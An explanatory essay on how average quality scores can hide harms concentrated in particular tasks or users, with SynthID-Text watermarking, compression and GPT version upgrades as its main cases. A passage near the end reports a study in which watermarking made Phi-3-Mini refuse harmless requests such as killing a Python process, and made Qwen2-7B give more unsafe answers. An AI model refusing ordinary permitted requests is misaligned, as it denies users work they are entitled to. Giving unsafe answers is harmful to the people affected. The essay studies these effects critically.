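# Average-case evaluations that hide harms concentrated in particular users and tasks

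## What an average quality score can leave out

Average-case evaluation judges a language model, or a change to one, by its mean score over many prompts or users. Companies often change the models they run by training them further, compressing them to run on cheaper hardware, rewriting their standing instructions, or adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the output that lets software recognize the text later. They then compare average quality before and after, and if the two scores are close, they announce that the change causes no measurable loss. This can be true on average even if the model has become much worse at a few kinds of task or for a few kinds of user.

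### Tokens, sampling and interventions

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that correspond very roughly to words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The serving software then draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer ends. Because of this step, called sampling, the same prompt can produce different answers.

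The probabilities depend on billions of numerical weights. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages in which these are usually set. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and in post-training, it learns to produce good responses to prompts.

An intervention here means any change to a model or its serving whose side effects are in question. Training interventions alter the weights, while decoding-time interventions alter only how the software picks tokens. SynthID-Text, the watermark that Google DeepMind built for its Gemini models, is a decoding-time intervention. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* that it modifies only the sampling procedure. Such a change can affect the output much more where many tokens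 would do, as in a poem, than where one token holds nearly all the probability, as in the middle of a multiplication. This is reason enough to expect unequal effects across tasks.

### Taking the claim apart

When Google DeepMind (2024) extended SynthID to text, it said the watermark worked "without impacting the quality, accuracy, creativity or speed" of generation. To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know which intervention the developer tested, how it measured quality, whose prompts it used, and how small a loss the test could have detected.

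Descriptions of an intervention often leave out details that can affect the results. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, a textbook on estimating effects from data, imagine two randomized trials of the same operation, with identical populations and identical protocols that don't specify which surgeon treats which patient. In one trial, the experienced surgeons take the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies; in the other, inexperienced surgeons operate on many high-risk patients, and deaths are far more common. "Compression" is similarly vague. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared two common methods of storing a model's weights in 4 bits each. Redrawing the calibration sample, the text used to tune the compression, was alone sufficient to reverse which method scored higher in 5 of 8 comparisons. SynthID-Text also has one configuration meant to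 preserve quality and another that sacrifices some quality for easier detection, so a finding about the first does not carry over to the second.

The choice of measure can affect a score more than the intervention being tested. Singh took one uncompressed model's answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from the text. Reported accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, a larger change than any compression effect in the same study.

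An average score also depends on the mix of prompts, so an average over one population of users is a poor guide to an average over another. Chatterji and colleagues classified a sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations and found that programming accounted for 4.2% of messages. Writing of all kinds made up about 24% by mid-2025, and fiction was the rarest of its five subtypes. On Claude.ai, coding was 35% of use in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Even for one company, the figure depends on the method of counting. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), which sorts conversations by what they produce, puts code and technical work at about a sixth.

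Developers most often leave out the size of the smallest loss that the test could have detected. To find out whether a new version caused a difference in scores, a developer randomly assigns users or prompts to the old or new version. With a fixed set of test prompts, the developer can instead run both versions on every prompt. The result is an estimate of the effect with a 95% confidence interval, which is a range computed by a method that captures the true effect in 95% of repeated studies. If the estimate is zero and the interval extends 0.2 points in each direction, a loss of one point is very unlikely, but if it extends 15 points, a serious loss is still possible.

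Confident wording can accompany wide intervals. *Aggron* (2026), which presents a method for compressing the working memory of AI agents, calls two compressed versions "as accurate as vanilla", meaning the unmodified system, because every difference lay within run-to-run noise. That noise was 7 to 9 percentage points in either direction on the software benchmark SWE-bench. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work with only 30 to 40 scored tasks, it was 12 to 20 points, so a real ten-point fall could have passed as noise. The paper acknowledges that its Terminal-Bench differences are the least resolved.

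Failing to find a loss does not show that any loss is small. To show that, a developer has to set a margin in advance, the largest loss worth ignoring, and test against it. Singh audited 16 published claims that compression had left a model equivalent or nearly equivalent to the original. None stated a margin. Ten relied on words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a measured result rather than a tolerance set beforehand. Singh calls none of the claims false and thinks several are very probably correct, but readers have no declared standard to check them against.

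### How group effects add up to the average

Suppose that a developer has settled all of this, and has even measured the average over real traffic without error. Harm to a group can still drop out, for purely arithmetical reasons. Sort the prompts into groups that do not overlap and that together cover everything. The group effect is the change in mean quality within one group (statisticians call it a conditional average effect), and the average effect is the change in mean quality over all prompts. Then:

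average effect = sum over all groups of (share of traffic × group effect)

The formula is exact as long as both versions receive the same mix of prompts. It adds up the changes group by group, then divides by the total number of prompts.

Take an invented intervention on a service with five kinds of traffic, with quality scored from 0 to 100:

| Kind of task | Share of traffic | Group effect (points) | Contribution to the average (points) |
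|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40% | +0.3 | +0.12 |
| Factual questions | 40% | +0.1 | +0.04 |
| Practical writing | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| Argument | 1% | −6 | −0.06 |
| Poetry | 1% | −10 | −0.10 |
| All traffic | 100% | | 0 |

The average effect is exactly zero. A larger sample would not help, because there is no loss in the overall mean to find.

The average hides the losses here through dilution and cancellation. Dilution makes a large loss in a small group look like a tiny change in the overall mean. Poetry falls by 10 points but takes only 0.10 off the average, whereas the same fall in coding would take off 4 points, and nobody would release the model. Cancellation occurs when gains in some groups offset losses in others. Without the gains in coding and factual questions, the average effect would have been −0.16, which is small but in principle detectable. Hardly any programmer would notice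 the gains, but they are enough to offset that drop in the average.

Averages can hide harm in medicine too. Lecture slides from UPC, a university in Barcelona, give the example of a heart transplant that raises the risk of death in women and lowers it in men, so the average effect across the whole population is zero even though the transplant affects both sexes.

When a language model is modified, gains and losses on individual test items commonly cancel out. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original from public records. In 145 of them the two versions had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those 145 they differed in which questions they got right. Training can have the same effect. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) describes a small model trained on medical questions and then tested on four other tasks. On average, 3.56% of its answers on those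 tasks went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, for a net change of +0.05 percentage points. An item that one version gets right and the other gets wrong is called a flip. Some flips are sampling noise, and the real ones may be scattered across topics without hurting any recognizable group. Flips show that an average can stay nearly the same while many individual answers change, but finding out whether the losses are concentrated in one area, such as poetry, requires a separate test.

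The weights in the formula need as much scrutiny as the effects. If 19 percentage points of the example's traffic moved from coding to poetry, as might be the case on a site for amateur writers, the same intervention would lower the average score by about 2 points. Most benchmarks count every item equally instead of using traffic shares, so a task's weight depends on how many of its items the compilers happened to include. In a live test lasting weeks, users who dislike the new poems may stop asking for them. The two versions then no longer receive the same mix of requests, and the raw difference in means can make the new version look better than it is.

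A group effect is also an average, so it can hide differences within the group. The 10-point loss in poetry could be a 20-point loss on rhymed verse and no loss on free verse, if each made up half of the poetry requests.

### Three ways a harm goes unseen

Sometimes the test leaves the group out. If the example excluded argument and poetry, the average effect over the remaining 98% of traffic would be a gain of about 0.16 points. This happens without any intent to deceive, since people who compile benchmarks prefer questions with checkable answers. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compares climate benchmarks with real conversations and finds that the benchmarks concentrate on science and fact lookup, while users want broader, applied knowledge and structured explanations. Such omissions can also mislead a developer's own staff. Anthropic's *An update on recent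 Claude Code quality reports* recounts how a new instruction passed the company's chosen evaluations and shipped before a wider set of evaluations showed a 3% drop on one of the added tests.

In other cases the evaluation includes the group but has too little data on it. A random sample of 10,000 prompts from the example's traffic would contain about 100 requests for poems. Other things being equal, the confidence interval for poetry would be ten times as wide as the one for the whole sample. The test would therefore have low power for poetry, meaning a low probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists.

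Even when an evaluation includes enough of the affected users or tasks, its measure may be unable to detect the loss in quality. A grader that checks only whether a poem is grammatical and on topic will give full marks to a dull one. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) points out that many behavioral tests reduce an answer to a single token, such as "Yes" or "No". Two versions of a model may agree on that token but differ in how they elaborate, hedge or justify it.

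*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on IFBench, a test of following exact instructions. Each model answered every question 50 times. The newer model scored 3.9 points lower under strict scoring, but the same responses scored only 0.04 points lower under loose scoring, which allows certain differences in surface format. Both scores are valid, since a misplaced heading will break a program that parses the output but probably won't matter to a person reading the answer.

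Very easy and very hard questions can hide differences between two versions, as a lenient grader can. If both versions always answer a question correctly, or always miss it, they get the same score on it. Xu and Wu screened candidate benchmarks by drawing 30 items from each and looking for those on which at least one of three models succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time. Two of the 30 items from MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge, met this criterion.

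Of these problems, more data fixes only the shortage of examples. Adding ten times as many coding prompts won't measure how well a model writes poetry, and a grader that can't detect dull writing will still miss it after grading a million poems.

### Why developers report averages anyway

Developers have good reasons to rely on the average. It uses every observation, so it is usually the most precise number an evaluation of a given size can yield, and a fall in it is hard to dismiss. A developer who commits to one overall score before the test also has little room to pick a flattering result afterwards, whereas anyone who can look through twenty groups will probably find, by chance alone, one that seems harmed and another that seems helped.

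The average also suits the decision a company usually faces. It ships one version to everybody and wants to know whether total quality across all its traffic went up or down, which the average effect measures if the weights are right. But relying on the average involves a value judgment that every prompt counts the same and that a slight gain for many programmers can outweigh a large loss for a few poets. That judgment may be reasonable for a change in tone, but it is harder to defend when the few users who lose out are asking about medication.

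An average does not always hide harm to a particular group. *Heterogeneity of treatment effects*, a section of Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes two studies of Home Energy Reports, which use social norms to persuade households to save electricity. Researchers had worried that the reports might lead some people to use more. Allcott studied 600,000 households and found that the heaviest users cut back twice as much as those in the middle of the heavy-user group, and that even the lightest users did not increase their consumption. Costa and Kahn suspected that people of certain political leanings would react against the reports. When they estimated the effect separately for each group, they found broadly similar savings across ideologies, close to the overall average of 2.1%.

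## Testing the claim that text watermarks do not lower quality

SynthID-Text, the watermark in Google's Gemini models, is a useful example because much about it is public. Its developers published the algorithm, proved a result about how it affects the model's word choice, and analyzed about 20 million live responses produced with and without it. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models would carry a version of the same watermark, and thousands of people argued online about whether it would make the writing worse.

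### How SynthID-Text picks a word

When a model has several acceptable next tokens, the serving software normally picks one using a random number. SynthID-Text replaces that number with one that anyone with the secret key can reproduce later. Dathathri and colleagues explain that, at each step, the software feeds the key and the four most recent tokens into a hash function, which turns them into a number called the seed. The same key and tokens always produce the same seed, but changing even one token produces a seed that looks unrelated.

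The seed fixes a series of scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, as if by tossing a coin. The software then runs a knockout tournament. With three scoring functions, it draws eight candidate tokens according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely token can enter several times, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the candidate that scores higher under the first function advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The software then pairs the four winners and compares them using the second function, and compares the last two using the third. The winner becomes the next token of the text. Most of the published experiments used 30 of these rounds, or layers.

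Someone with the key can check a text for the watermark by recomputing the scores of its tokens and taking the mean. The mean is about one half for ordinary text and higher for watermarked text, because high-scoring tokens were more likely to be chosen. The difference is clearer in longer texts.

A single layer with two equally likely words shows what the tournament does to the probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" and could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Suppose the model gives each word a probability of 0.5. The software draws two candidates: both are "overcast" a quarter of the time, both are "grey" a quarter of the time, and half the time there is one of each. If the seed scores "overcast" 1 and "grey" 0, then "overcast" wins every mixed pair, and its probability rises to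 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75. The other seeds work out as follows:

| Score of "overcast" | Score of "grey" | Probability of "overcast" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average over seeds | | 0.5 |

The four combinations are equally likely, so on average "overcast" keeps the probability that the model gave it. The same holds for any number of words with any probabilities. Suppose a token has probability p and score g, and G is the total probability of the tokens that score 1. A single layer changes the token's probability to p × (1 + g − G). Over many seeds, g and G both average one half, so the token's average probability is p.

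The formula also shows why the watermark can barely change the token probabilities in a sum. After "2 + 2 =", a model might give "4" a probability of 0.99. The least favorable seed lowers that only to 0.98, whereas it cuts "overcast" from 0.5 to 0.25. The usual measure of how much room the watermark has is entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability evenly over many possible next tokens and low when one token has nearly all of it.

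The shifts compound over 30 layers, so most seeds end up giving nearly all of the probability to one of two words that were about equally likely at first. The next context has a different seed, which may well favor the other word.

### A guarantee that is itself an average

Dathathri and colleagues call a watermark non-distortionary if, averaged over its random seeds, it leaves the model's output distribution unchanged. This property holds for each prompt separately, which makes it much more reassuring than a mean score over mixed traffic. If the seeds behave like independent random draws, a watermarked model asked for a sonnet is exactly as likely to write any particular sonnet as it was without the watermark. Its expected score is therefore the same on any measure that scores one answer at a time. This is also true for code, argument and every other task, so an average over tasks cannot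 hide an expected loss in one of them.

Watermarking can lower quality when seeds repeat within an answer. A song's refrain, for example, repeats the same four tokens, which produce the same seed and push the next word in the same direction every time. Earlier research found that this could trap a model in repeating loops. SynthID-Text avoids the problem by not watermarking any token whose four preceding tokens have already served as a seed in the same answer. This rule extends the guarantee from a single token to the whole answer.

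Stronger versions of the guarantee cover several answers taken together, but they require more computation and make the watermark harder to detect. Dathathri and colleagues chose the version that covers one answer, and they acknowledge that it somewhat reduces the diversity between responses. In the example with the two words about the weather, two answers to the same request will differ at that point half the time without a watermark. With one layer they differ about 44% of the time, because both use the same seed and it often favors the same word in each. With 30 layers they rarely differ. Someone who regenerates a poem ten times and keeps the best one may therefore get a worse result, even though each poem, taken alone, is as good as it would be without the watermark.

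The guarantee also requires exactly two candidates in each match. The configuration that trades some quality for easier detection uses more than two, which distorts the output. With three candidates, a word that the model would choose 90% of the time is chosen 88.2% of the time after a single layer, averaged over seeds, and the other 1.8 percentage points go to less likely words.

Finally, averaging over seeds means averaging over possible keys, but a company might use a single key for everyone. This may hardly matter for long and varied text, which contains many different contexts. But if the same context recurs in millions of answers, the watermark would bias the choice of the next word in the same way in all of them.

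### What the Gemini experiment measured

In their live test, Dathathri and colleagues sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Users could rate the answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark, and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The comparison was well designed in that it used real queries, random assignment made the two groups comparable, and the people who asked the questions judged the answers. But it covered 20 million responses, not 20 million ratings. Both rates are shares of the feedback received, so they leave out responses that users didn't rate. If, for illustration, 1% of responses were rated, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.4 percentage points each way, ten times as far as if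 every response were rated. If only a small share of the ratings were for poems, even a ten-point fall in their thumbs-up rate would change the overall rate too little to detect.

The two percentages are also hard to interpret. If thumbs-up and thumbs-down are shares of the same pool of ratings, they add up to 100%, so one cannot rise by 0.01 points while the other falls by 0.02. Rounding could explain the mismatch, since a true change of 0.015 points can round either way. The figures could also be relative changes. If two-thirds of the ratings were positive, a shift of about 0.007 points would be 0.01% of the thumbs-up share and 0.02% of the thumbs-down share. The difference is tiny either way, but to calculate what the test could have missed, a reader needs to know which interpretation is right and how many ratings there were.

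The researchers also ran a smaller test and published its data. Gemma 7B-IT, a small open model, generated watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions from the ELI5 dataset, which are in English and call for explanations several sentences long. Human raters compared the answers side by side on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. They showed no significant preference on any of the five, whether or not the analysis included ties. There was also no significant difference on automated benchmarks or in perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model.

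Dathathri and colleagues conclude that the watermark "causes no loss in text quality". For explanatory answers, the ratings and the mathematics support each other, although the main article sets no margin for how small a loss would count as none. For poetry, the claim rests mostly on the mathematical proof. The ratings are much weaker evidence about verse or style, because raters judged explanations, and none of the five aspects they rated was rhythm, voice or originality, though their view of overall quality might reflect these. The Gemini traffic presumably included some poems, but the overall rates mix them with everything else. Neither test could detect a loss of variety between answers, because users and raters judged each answer individually.

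### The dispute of August 2026

Google's deployment drew little public attention, but watermarks became a public controversy after Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on August 2, 2026. The article requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way and ensure it can be detected. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). About 190 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a voluntary code of practice that accepts watermarking as one way to meet the obligation (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*).

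Anthropic applied its watermark worldwide. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press officers that using Claude only to tidy or translate a release could mark it as AI-generated. But the angriest complaints were about quality, especially the quality of code, and some users canceled their subscriptions.

Anthropic responded on August 14 that its version of SynthID-Text has no "practical impact on the quality or content of Claude's outputs". It said that internal testing had shown no effect on content, creativity or readability, but gave no figures and did not say which tasks it had tested. The other evidence it cited, the Gemini experiment and the side-by-side ratings, came from Google and concerned models other than Claude.

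Some of these claims are stronger than others. Anthropic's support page, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, says that the watermark "doesn't change the meaning, quality, or readability" of a response, without the qualifier "practical". Google's developer documentation makes the weaker claim that SynthID-Text does not significantly affect quality.

In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, the blogger John Gruber (2026) holds Anthropic to the claim on its support page. He considers it unacceptable for a tool to give up even "an iota" of clarity or quality to hide clues about a text's origin. That amounts to a margin of zero, which no experiment can show that a product meets, because every confidence interval has some width. Only a proof could. The proof for SynthID-Text comes close, since it shows no loss in the expected quality of a single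 answer, but it holds only on average over keys and does not cover variety between answers.

404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* objects that AI companies see words as interchangeable and have no idea how to judge writing. This is a fair criticism of how companies measure quality. Someone who thinks it hardly matters whether a sentence ends in "overcast" or "grey" is unlikely to devise a test that tells them apart, and in metrical verse the two extra syllables of "overcast" could ruin the line. But ordinary sampling also chooses between the two words at random, so if "grey" is the wrong word, a model without a watermark writes it just as often. The objection applies to random word choice in general. It counts against the watermark only if the watermark makes the wrong word more frequent, which could happen with a distortionary configuration or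 with an unlucky key in a context that keeps recurring.

Outsiders cannot rule out either possibility for Claude. Anthropic says that its method changes only the source of the randomness, which fits the non-distortionary configuration. It also says that the watermark does not apply where choosing a different term would break a piece of code. This might happen naturally when entropy is low, or the software might switch the watermark off below some threshold. Nemecek and colleagues list the threshold, watermark strength and key handling among the details that nobody outside the company can inspect.

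By early December, the watermark covered models from the new Claude Fable 5.2 back to the much older Opus 3, according to Anthropic's support page. Its detector was still in private preview, open to regulators, fact-checkers, independent researchers and some other organizations. Most people could not test a text for the watermark, as Stellman (2026) observed in November in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

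### A test on two open models

Nemecek and colleagues could not turn off the watermark in Claude, so they ran the public SynthID-Text code, in its non-distortionary configuration, on two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered each of 500 open-ended questions three times, once with the watermark, once without it but with the same sampling seed, and once without it and with a different seed. The sampling seed is the number that starts off the software's random choices.

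That extra answer is the best feature of the design, because the gap between two runs of an unchanged model indicates how much scores differ by chance. The researchers also decided before they began that they would treat the versions as equivalent if perplexity changed by no more than 5%, the watermarked text won between 45% and 55% of blind comparisons, and the share of working programs changed by no more than five percentage points. To measure that share, they had each model attempt 364 programming problems ten times under each of the three conditions.

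| Measure (95% interval in brackets) | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of prose: effect of the watermark | −0.3% (−2.2 to +1.6) | −0.3% (−2.7 to +2.3) |
| Perplexity of prose: effect of a new sampling seed | 0.0% (−1.9 to +2.0) | +1.5% (−1.3 to +4.3) |
| Win rate of watermarked prose | 50.1% (48.4 to 51.8) | 51.5% (49.0 to 54.0) |
| Working programs, with and without the watermark | 61.8% and 61.4% | 60.7% and 63.8% |
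| Working programs: effect of the watermark | +0.4 points (−1.4 to +2.1) | −3.1 points (excludes zero, extends just past −5) |

On prose, both models' scores stayed within every margin, and the watermark changed them no more than a new sampling seed did. Watermarked and unwatermarked answers were also about as similar in meaning as two unwatermarked answers were. These results limit how large the average loss could be on these measures, but the measures are fairly insensitive. A language model compared the answers and rated most pairs as ties, which keeps the win rate near 50% whichever version is better. All the prompts were in English, and none of the tests involved verse.

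The results for code differ between the models. Gemma did equally well with and without the watermark. Llama's success rate was 3.1 percentage points lower with it, and changing the sampling seed caused no comparable drop. The interval around that estimate extends past five points, so Llama also failed the researchers' own test of equivalence. Nemecek and colleagues call the loss small and consider the public's skepticism about quality largely disproportionate. That seems right as a response to the claim that watermarks inevitably ruin code, but a programmer who relied on this version of Llama would have some reason to complain. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark. These could not have contributed to the loss, so among the programs that changed, the success rate fell by 4 to 4.5 points.

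It isn't clear why Llama's score fell, since the proof predicts no change on average over keys. The drop may be due to chance, because the study made several comparisons and each could have produced a false positive. Or the key may have favored the wrong tokens in contexts that are common in code. Repeating the experiment with many keys would help distinguish these explanations. If Llama's scores scattered evenly around 63.8%, by more than sampling noise would explain, then the guarantee would hold on average, but a company that had deployed the original key would still be serving worse code.

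The watermark was also much harder to detect in code than in prose. Nemecek and colleagues' detector scored 0.55 and 0.57 on code and 0.78 and 0.82 on prose, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. So the only measurable harm appeared where the watermark could change the text least. This might be due to chance, or the prose evaluation might have been less sensitive. A program either passes its tests or fails them, whereas a judge that calls most pairs of essays a tie could easily miss a loss of similar size.

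### Watermarks that did change how models behaved

Researchers have found larger side effects with other watermarks. Many of these are green-list schemes, which distort the output by design: they use a secret key to split the vocabulary into green and red lists at each step, then raise the model's scores for the green tokens. Nemecek and colleagues cite a study in which applying such a watermark to every token lowered the share of working programs, and restricting it to high-entropy tokens largely reversed the drop.

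Singh and Zou (2023), in *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking*, had Llama-2-7B continue 1,003 passages from Wikipedia, news articles and scientific abstracts, with and without a green-list watermark. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the unwatermarked version 67.4% of the time and the watermarked one 25.5% of the time. The watermarked texts did worst on coherence, depth and use of examples, while more than half of the pairs tied on accuracy. Part of the gap came from using a strong watermark. At the weakest setting tested, the judge could not reliably tell the versions apart.

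Singh and Zou also tested a watermark designed to be distortion-free, another name for non-distortionary, and it did just as badly. The judge preferred the unwatermarked text 67.5% of the time and the watermarked text 25.3%. On scientific abstracts it preferred the unwatermarked text 84% of the time, so the average understated the loss for academic prose. Singh and Zou ran this watermark with a single default key, so the guarantee, which averages over keys, does not strictly apply to their test. The judge and the model are also old, and the watermark was not SynthID-Text. Still, the result suggests that a proof of non-distortion should not replace testing the software.

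Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, measured behavior that quality ratings rarely capture. They tested a green-list watermark and Gumbel, a distortion-free scheme that always gives the same answer to the same prompt if the key stays fixed. They did not test SynthID-Text. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, all four main models scored lower with either watermark, and the green-list scheme lowered scores more.

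The effects on safety differed between models. Verma and colleagues gave the models harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process." Phi-3-Mini's rate of needless refusals rose by 14.2% with the green-list watermark and by 43.5% with Gumbel. Qwen2-7B's fell by 7.0% with the green-list watermark and by 9.1% with Gumbel, while its rate of unsafe answers rose by 1.2% and 3.9%. Averaging the two models' rates of unsafe answers would partly hide this increase, because Phi-3-Mini gave fewer unsafe answers when watermarked. Someone who looked only at Phi-3-Mini's unsafe answers would conclude that the watermark had made it safer, when it had mostly made it refuse more.

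To explain how a distortion-free watermark could change refusals by 43.5%, Verma and colleagues argue that such schemes preserve the average distribution but restrict the randomness in any actual run. This might affect refusals through the first word of the answer. Chat software usually ends every prompt with the same marker to show where the model's turn begins. If the seed depends only on the last few tokens, every answer then starts from the same seed. Refusals often begin with a stock phrase, so a seed that happens to favor its opening word would raise the refusal rate across the whole benchmark. Another key might lower it. This is a conjecture about their result, but the published version of SynthID-Text also takes the first token's seed from the end of the prompt, and its rule against reusing a context normally applies only within a single answer. Measuring refusals under several keys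 would be an easy way to check whether the problem is real.

These findings may not carry over to Gemini or Claude. Verma and colleagues mostly ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, which samples from the model's unadjusted probabilities. They note that products typically use about 0.7, which concentrates the probability on likely tokens and leaves a watermark less room to change the output, though they still saw appreciable effects above 0.6. They also propose generating two to four watermarked answers and keeping the one that a separate scoring model ranks highest, which brought truthfulness and safety back to their original levels or better. This would probably improve an unwatermarked model too, so the recovery does not mean that the watermark has become harmless.

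Other results are more encouraging. *TextSeal* (2026) describes a distortion-free watermark that uses two keys to restore variety between answers. In 6,000 side-by-side comparisons across five languages, it made no perceptible difference to quality. In *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs*, Le, Ritter and Goyal (2026) found that even a green-list watermark left the quality score of German-to-English translations unchanged at 87.4, although the watermark was hard to detect. A translator, like a programmer, has few acceptable words to choose from. Watermarking may harm rhymed verse more, since a poet has many words to choose from in the middle of a line but almost none at the end.

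Comparing a deployed model's answers to the same prompts with the watermark on and off would settle whether the watermark lowers quality. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company can produce these matched outputs by changing one setting, and that none had released any as of September 2026.

OpenAI may since have made it possible for outsiders to run the comparison themselves. *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the company announced a watermark in October for output generated in the EU. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. The system, textGrain, covers ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex for eligible EU users, but *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that customers anywhere can choose to turn it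 on if they use the API, the interface for other companies' software. If that option changes nothing else, a researcher could request the same few hundred sonnets several times each, with the watermark off and then on, and compare the poems' quality and how much they vary.

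## Cases where the average held and some tasks got worse

Researchers have run matched comparisons of this kind on new model versions and on compressed models. Anthropic and OpenAI have also admitted to performance losses they learned of largely from users' complaints. The evidence ranges from an archive of 135,000 answers to a remark at a public meeting, so some of these cases are much stronger evidence than others.

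### Fifty answers to every question

When a vendor retires a commercial model, companies that build software on it have to move to its successor. Xu and Wu studied how such a move affects answers to individual questions by comparing three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered 500 graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH and the 300 prompts of IFBench, 50 times each under identical settings.

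Xu and Wu compared each problem's success rate over fifty runs of each model, which separates real changes from luck. If a model solves a problem 60% of the time, then 48% of the time one of two runs will succeed and the other will fail, even though the model hasn't changed.

An item counts as a reliable regression if its success rate falls by at least 20 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large. Because hundreds of tests would produce many false alarms, Xu and Wu also applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%. A fall from 50 correct answers out of 50 to 40 meets both conditions. A fall from 30 to 20 is just as large, but it doesn't count because chance alone would produce a difference at least that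 large about 7% of the time. A reliable improvement is a rise that meets the same conditions.

Xu and Wu then checked the rule on data that contained no real change. For each item, they pooled the 100 answers from two models, randomly shuffled the model labels, and reran the whole procedure. In every comparison, the rule flagged no items in at least 95% of the 1,000 shuffles.

On the real data, every comparison had items that reliably improved and items that reliably regressed:

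| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in mean score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
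| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

A customer who looked only at the means would have seen a gain in six of the nine rows, but between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items in each of those rows reliably regressed. The finding doesn't depend much on the 20-point threshold, since between 3% and 7.3% regressed with a threshold of 25 points.

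A single run would have been an unreliable way to identify the items that got worse. Xu and Wu drew one answer per model for each item and checked which answers changed between right and wrong. Of the 202 reliable regressions across the nine rows, 87 went from right to wrong, 105 showed no change, and 10 went from wrong to right. About half of the right-to-wrong changes in the single answers were not reliable regressions.

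The percentages in the table are probably higher than a typical customer would see, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. They also tested the models one after another between July 30 and August 13, 2026, so any change OpenAI made to how it served its models during those two weeks would look like a difference between versions.

Reliable regressions, like flips, may be scattered across topics without harming any identifiable group. On SuperGPQA, 25 of the 500 questions regressed with the upgrade to GPT-5.5. Xu and Wu's breakdown by subject suggests some concentration but doesn't establish it. Medicine scores fell by 3.2 points with that upgrade while the overall score rose, but there were only 57 medical questions, so the fall is equivalent to fewer than two questions going from always right to always wrong. Sol more than reversed that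 fall. Military science scores fell by 27.5 points, but there were only four questions.

In Xu and Wu's data, token use also rose much more for a minority of requests than for the typical one. On IFBench, the median request took 13% more tokens with Sol than with GPT-5.5, but the 95th percentile, which only one request in 20 exceeds, rose by 68%. Tokens count against usage quotas, so a customer with many of these heavy requests would have reached the quota much sooner than the median suggests. Xu and Wu quote Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who acknowledged in a July 2026 discussion of quotas that the team had focused on average and median usage before launching Sol and had missed cases where usage was much higher.

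### Stereotypes and forgotten facts after compression

Developers usually check a compressed model with an average score, so studies of compression can compare that score with the effects on particular groups. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) applied 11 compression methods to three open models with 8 or 9 billion weights each. Some methods used quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits, and the others used pruning, which deletes weights or whole layers.

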